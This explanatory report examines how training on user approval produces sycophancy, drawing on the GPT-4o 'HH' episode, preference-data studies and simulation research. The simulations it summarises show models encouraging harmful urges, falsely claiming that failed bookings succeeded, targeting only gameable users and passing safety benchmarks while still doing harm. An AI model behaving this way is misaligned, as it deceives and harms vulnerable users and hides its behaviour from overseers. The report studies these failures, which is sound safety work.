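*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that OpenAI A/B tested several candidate versions and that the winner was one employees called HH. Users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH prolonged conversations too much and praised users extravagantly.

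OpenAI has records of its training changes, test results and testers' reports, but it inferred the cause. It "believes" that the changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user ratings "likely" amplified the shift. It also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a broad effect. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report more definitely that OpenAI's teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. Neither account isolates the effect of the ratings by comparing HH with the same update trained without them.

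After the withdrawal, OpenAI added sycophancy tests to its launch process and committed to blocking a launch over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good. But the late-March version it restored was sycophantic too, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries.

*GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes how OpenAI changed the reward for its next major model by scoring answers for sycophancy and using the scores in training. On a fixed set of test conversations, the sycophancy score fell from .145 for GPT-4o to .052 for GPT-5's main chat model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% for paying users.

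This is the best evidence that a team can reduce the problem by measuring it directly. The strength of the evidence depends on how well the score captures sycophancy, because a model could also improve its score with flattery that the grader misses. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, calls subtler sycophancy a large improvement for now, but warns that users may eventually stop noticing it.

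### How strongly people prefer agreement

OpenAI's inference assumes that ratings favour agreeable answers. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin et al., 2026) tested this assumption on three public datasets in which people chose between answers. A language model graded how far each answer validated the user's claim and whether the claim deserved validation. Its grades matched human labels on about 92% of the examples used to check them.

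The table shows how often the preferred answer was the more validating one, minus how often it was the less validating one, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers playing users | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Real users | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

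The overall preference for validation is weak, and much of it is harmless because agreeing with a valid claim is correct. But users strongly favoured validation when their moral claims were wrong, while annotators slightly disfavoured it. The datasets also differ in their questions and instructions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the difference between users and annotators. The more validating answer may also have been better in other ways.

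A model can learn sycophancy even when most feedback rewards accuracy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) took prompts in which the user leans towards a wrong answer, sampled 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each, and scored them with public reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score. Training on such a reward model can teach a model to correct the user on most prompts and agree on the rest.

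Experiments show that people can prefer advice that harms their relationships. According to *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), 11 leading models endorsed users' actions 50% more often than humans did, even when users mentioned deceiving or manipulating someone. People who received sycophantic answers about a conflict trusted the AI more. They also became more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship.

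### Training on simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on approval alone to see what they would learn. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already had safety training, and repeated four steps:

1. The model answered simulated users, whose opening situations came from a pool of about 130,000 written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.
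2. A second language model, playing the user, rated the answers from 1 to 10.
3. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs-up examples and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down examples.
4. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO), which learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs, updated the model.

Every round used conversations with the latest model, so there was almost no off-policy error to correct, and the harm came from the reward.

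| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for a harmful urge, such as drinking or theft | To encourage the urge and leave out its consequences |
| Booking a trip, table or event | No mention that the booking tool had failed | To say the booking had succeeded, or talk the user out of it |
| Advice on trying something risky | A good experience after taking the risk | To steer hesitant users towards it |
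| Political questions | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds and grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a gambling addiction asked about selling medicine from the pharmacy to buy lottery tickets. The trained model called the plan clever and gave advice on how to avoid being noticed. Problematic behaviour also rose sharply in Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

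#### When only 2% of users reward harm

Williams and colleagues then assumed that most people seeking therapy-style help would reward honest advice. They made only 2% of the simulated users "gameable", meaning harmful encouragement could win their approval. The background notes for these users implied that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in this group while giving the others appropriate advice.

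The model could also learn to tell the two kinds of user apart when the notes didn't mention gullibility. In follow-up tests with equal numbers of each, it learned to use favourite colour instead, treating users who liked red as gameable and users who liked blue as not. When the opening situations were identical and only the conversation could reveal the difference, 75% of conversations with gameable users were harmful, compared with 20% of those with other users.

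Selecting conversations with extreme ratings may have helped the model learn from so few people. If every conversation with the 2% ranked in the top sixteenth, those conversations would make up 32% of the positive examples. Voluntary ratings can have a similar effect, since people who react strongly are more likely to leave a rating.

#### Remedies that failed or backfired

The first remedy was to mix standard safety data into every round. This barely reduced the harm, even when safety data made up 75% of the training set, but it improved scores on public tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so the model looked safer than it was. Even without the safety data, scores on those tests often changed little, and they did not change at all for the model trained with 2% gameable users.

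The second remedy used GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training. Williams and colleagues tried a general instruction, a list of principles, a five-point harm scale, and a version that used the removed conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version worked reliably. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the model from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the model then learned to discourage people from booking. This happened even though the filter's input showed the failed booking and its instructions said to treat hiding the failure as deception.

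Filtering failed in therapy-style chats for a different reason. The filter removed most of the harmful conversations, and those that remained were only borderline harmful. The model still learned to produce clearly harmful ones, apparently by extrapolating from small differences in approval.

Reading the model's reasoning wasn't a reliable safeguard either. When researchers had a trained model reason before answering, its reasoning almost always justified harmful advice as being in the user's interest.

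### Why the average hides targeting

Suppose the vulnerable 2% of users approve of manipulative answers 95% of the time and honest ones 50% of the time, while everyone else approves of manipulative answers 40% of the time and honest ones 70% of the time.

| Policy | Approval, other 98% | Approval, vulnerable 2% | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest with everyone | .70 | .50 | .696 |
| Manipulative with everyone | .40 | .95 | .411 |
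| Manipulative only with the 2% | .70 | .95 | .705 |

Manipulating everyone would sharply lower approval, so training discourages it. Manipulating only the 2% raises overall approval by .02 × (.95 − .50) = .009, or 0.9 percentage points. An A/B test would need about 41,000 ratings in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this change, which would then look like an improvement.

Within the vulnerable group, approval rises by 45 points, a change that a dozen ratings from each version would usually reveal. But the team would have to know which users to check, and any trait that correlates with vulnerability could identify the group. A more practical check is to find the kinds of conversation in which approval rose most and have people read the answers. Williams and colleagues recommend inspecting outputs on the training prompts, since general tests may lack the cues that trigger the harm.

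Another check is to ask the same question with different user profiles. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues did this with 14 models, adding a matching profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 percentage points. Earlier conversation with a different person also raised it, so part of the effect comes from any personal context. These results don't show that user feedback taught the models to agree more.

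### How far the simulations apply

The simulations show that this kind of training can produce targeted manipulation, but not how often it happens in real products. In them, the booking tool failed every time, and risky choices led to good experiences. Every therapy-style conversation concerned a harmful urge, so 2% of those users would be a far smaller share of all an assistant's users. Real training also combines user approval with other rewards. Williams and colleagues accept that parts of the set-up are unrealistic, but argue that the result matters if even a small minority of users gives feedback of this kind.

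Later evidence from real users supports that premise. *Who's in Charge?* searched rated conversations with the assistant Claude for those that might distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. Severe risks were rare. In the 1.5 million ordinary conversations that the paper also examined, the most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000.

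These ratings apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. They show that users can approve of potentially harmful conversations, but not that Claude learned to seek approval. The simulations and the real ratings support different parts of the argument, and none of this work demonstrates the whole process in a deployed assistant.

### Users who change with the model

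Importance weighting is only valid if people would still respond to each logged answer in the same way. A model that millions of people use every day can change their tastes and how much they rely on it.

Suppose 60% of users approve of being corrected when a log begins, but only 40% do after months with a flattering assistant. For a model that always corrects mistakes, an estimate from the old log would put approval at 60%, but the model would get 40% at launch. A short A/B test would measure the 40% accurately but miss any later recovery as people got used to honest answers. Treating each user's whole history as one long episode would in theory account for these changes, but the weights would be products over thousands of answers, so the estimate would have very high variance.

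*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of user discussions, found that some people who noticed sycophancy stopped conversing with the assistant and used it only for practical tasks. One commenter warned that lonely people start to accept the flattery. Later logs would then contain more feedback from people who accepted it and less from those who disliked it.

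The reaction to GPT-5 suggests that many users had grown attached to its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, some told OpenAI that the new model was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* notes that even people without delusions had formed powerful bonds with the older models. These complaints don't show how much GPT-4o changed its users, since some may have preferred a warm style from the start.

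Long-standing users may rate the same kind of answer differently from new users because using the assistant has changed their judgment, or because people who stay for months differ from those who have just arrived. A stronger test randomly assigns new users to two models for several months, then gives both groups the same model and compares their ratings. The log alone can't show why feedback has changed. For example, *Who's in Charge?* found that potentially harmful conversations became more common in Claude's feedback between late 2024 and late 2025, even within the riskiest topics, but could not establish whether the models had changed, users had become more open about their problems, or different people were leaving ratings.

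Fresh feedback corrects an outdated estimate of approval, but if people have come to depend on flattery, it will reward more of it. OpenAI responded to the complaints by making GPT-5 warmer. The company reported that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy, according to a notice quoted in *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a thread on its community forum. That result is worth checking independently, because training a model to be warmer can make it less accurate. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), such training raised error rates by 7.6 percentage points on ordinary questions and by 11.0 points when users also stated a belief.

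OpenAI also let users choose among several personalities. This gives people more control, but a preference for flattery would affect their choice. Platformer proposes giving users at least several months to move from an old model to a new one, which would ease the loss without training the new model to imitate the old.

### Harm after the reward has been counted

Suppose users ask an assistant for help with family quarrels. They give a thumbs-up to a ready-made message 90% of the time, and to questions that help them decide what to say 80% of the time. If, within a week, a third of those who liked the message regret sending it, its approval falls to 60%. But if the log only includes feedback from the first hour, the message will still be rated as the better answer.

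*Who's in Charge?* found about 50 cases in which people sent messages that Claude had drafted or coached, and often regretted it immediately. Some said the words weren't really theirs. Conversations with signs of such harmful actions had much lower approval than average. But conversations where people had adopted false beliefs had higher approval than average, and most of those users still held the beliefs. Waiting longer to measure reward can capture users' regret, but not harm they never recognise.

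A team can detect delayed regret by asking a random sample of users about the same answer after an hour, a week and a month. If approval falls faster for one kind of answer than another, the feedback window is too short. To detect false beliefs, somebody has to check the facts independently.

After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Return visits are an easy long-term measure, but they would not have caught this problem, because HH users came back more often. Hill and Valentino-DeVries also describe a month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused some of this, or people who were already struggling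 may have used ChatGPT more, but in either case frequent use is poor evidence of benefit.

Another remedy is to have experts define a good answer instead of waiting for users to report harm. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that an update made with more than 170 mental health experts reduced undesirable answers to people in distress by 65–80%. In a separate comparison, Common Sense Media and Stanford psychiatrists found GPT-5 better than GPT-4o at detecting mental health problems. But the head of the Stanford lab told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that GPT-5 missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. OpenAI said it had since made its safeguards more reliable in such conversations.

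This remedy can conflict with the metrics a company uses to judge its product. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users 5% by the end of the year.

### Whether real users expose what benchmarks miss

Cursor's developers argue that real users are harder to fool than simulated tests, although Composer's reward hacks had already shown that training can get around users too. OpenAI similarly says that real use reveals subtle problems in tone and style that its tests miss. The GPT-4o episode supports this. Users complained about the flattery as soon as the update came out. ChatGPT had told one of them, for example, that a mock proposal for a soggy-cereal café had potential. OpenAI reversed the update within days.

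But the useful evidence came from public complaints that people at OpenAI read and understood. Ratings and return visits in the A/B tests had favored the model. Those results were averages over everyone who tried it, while the complaints came from a vocal group that may have been unusually alert to flattery.

The flattery was also obvious and affected a great many people. Users are much less likely to expose a false booking confirmation before they travel, or bad advice given only to people who welcome it. The March version of GPT-4o was less blatantly flattering and became the default again after the withdrawal, although Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified nearly 50 mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI wasn't yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Its leaders had received puzzling, enthusiastic emails in March from people who believed that ChatGPT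 understood them as no person ever had.
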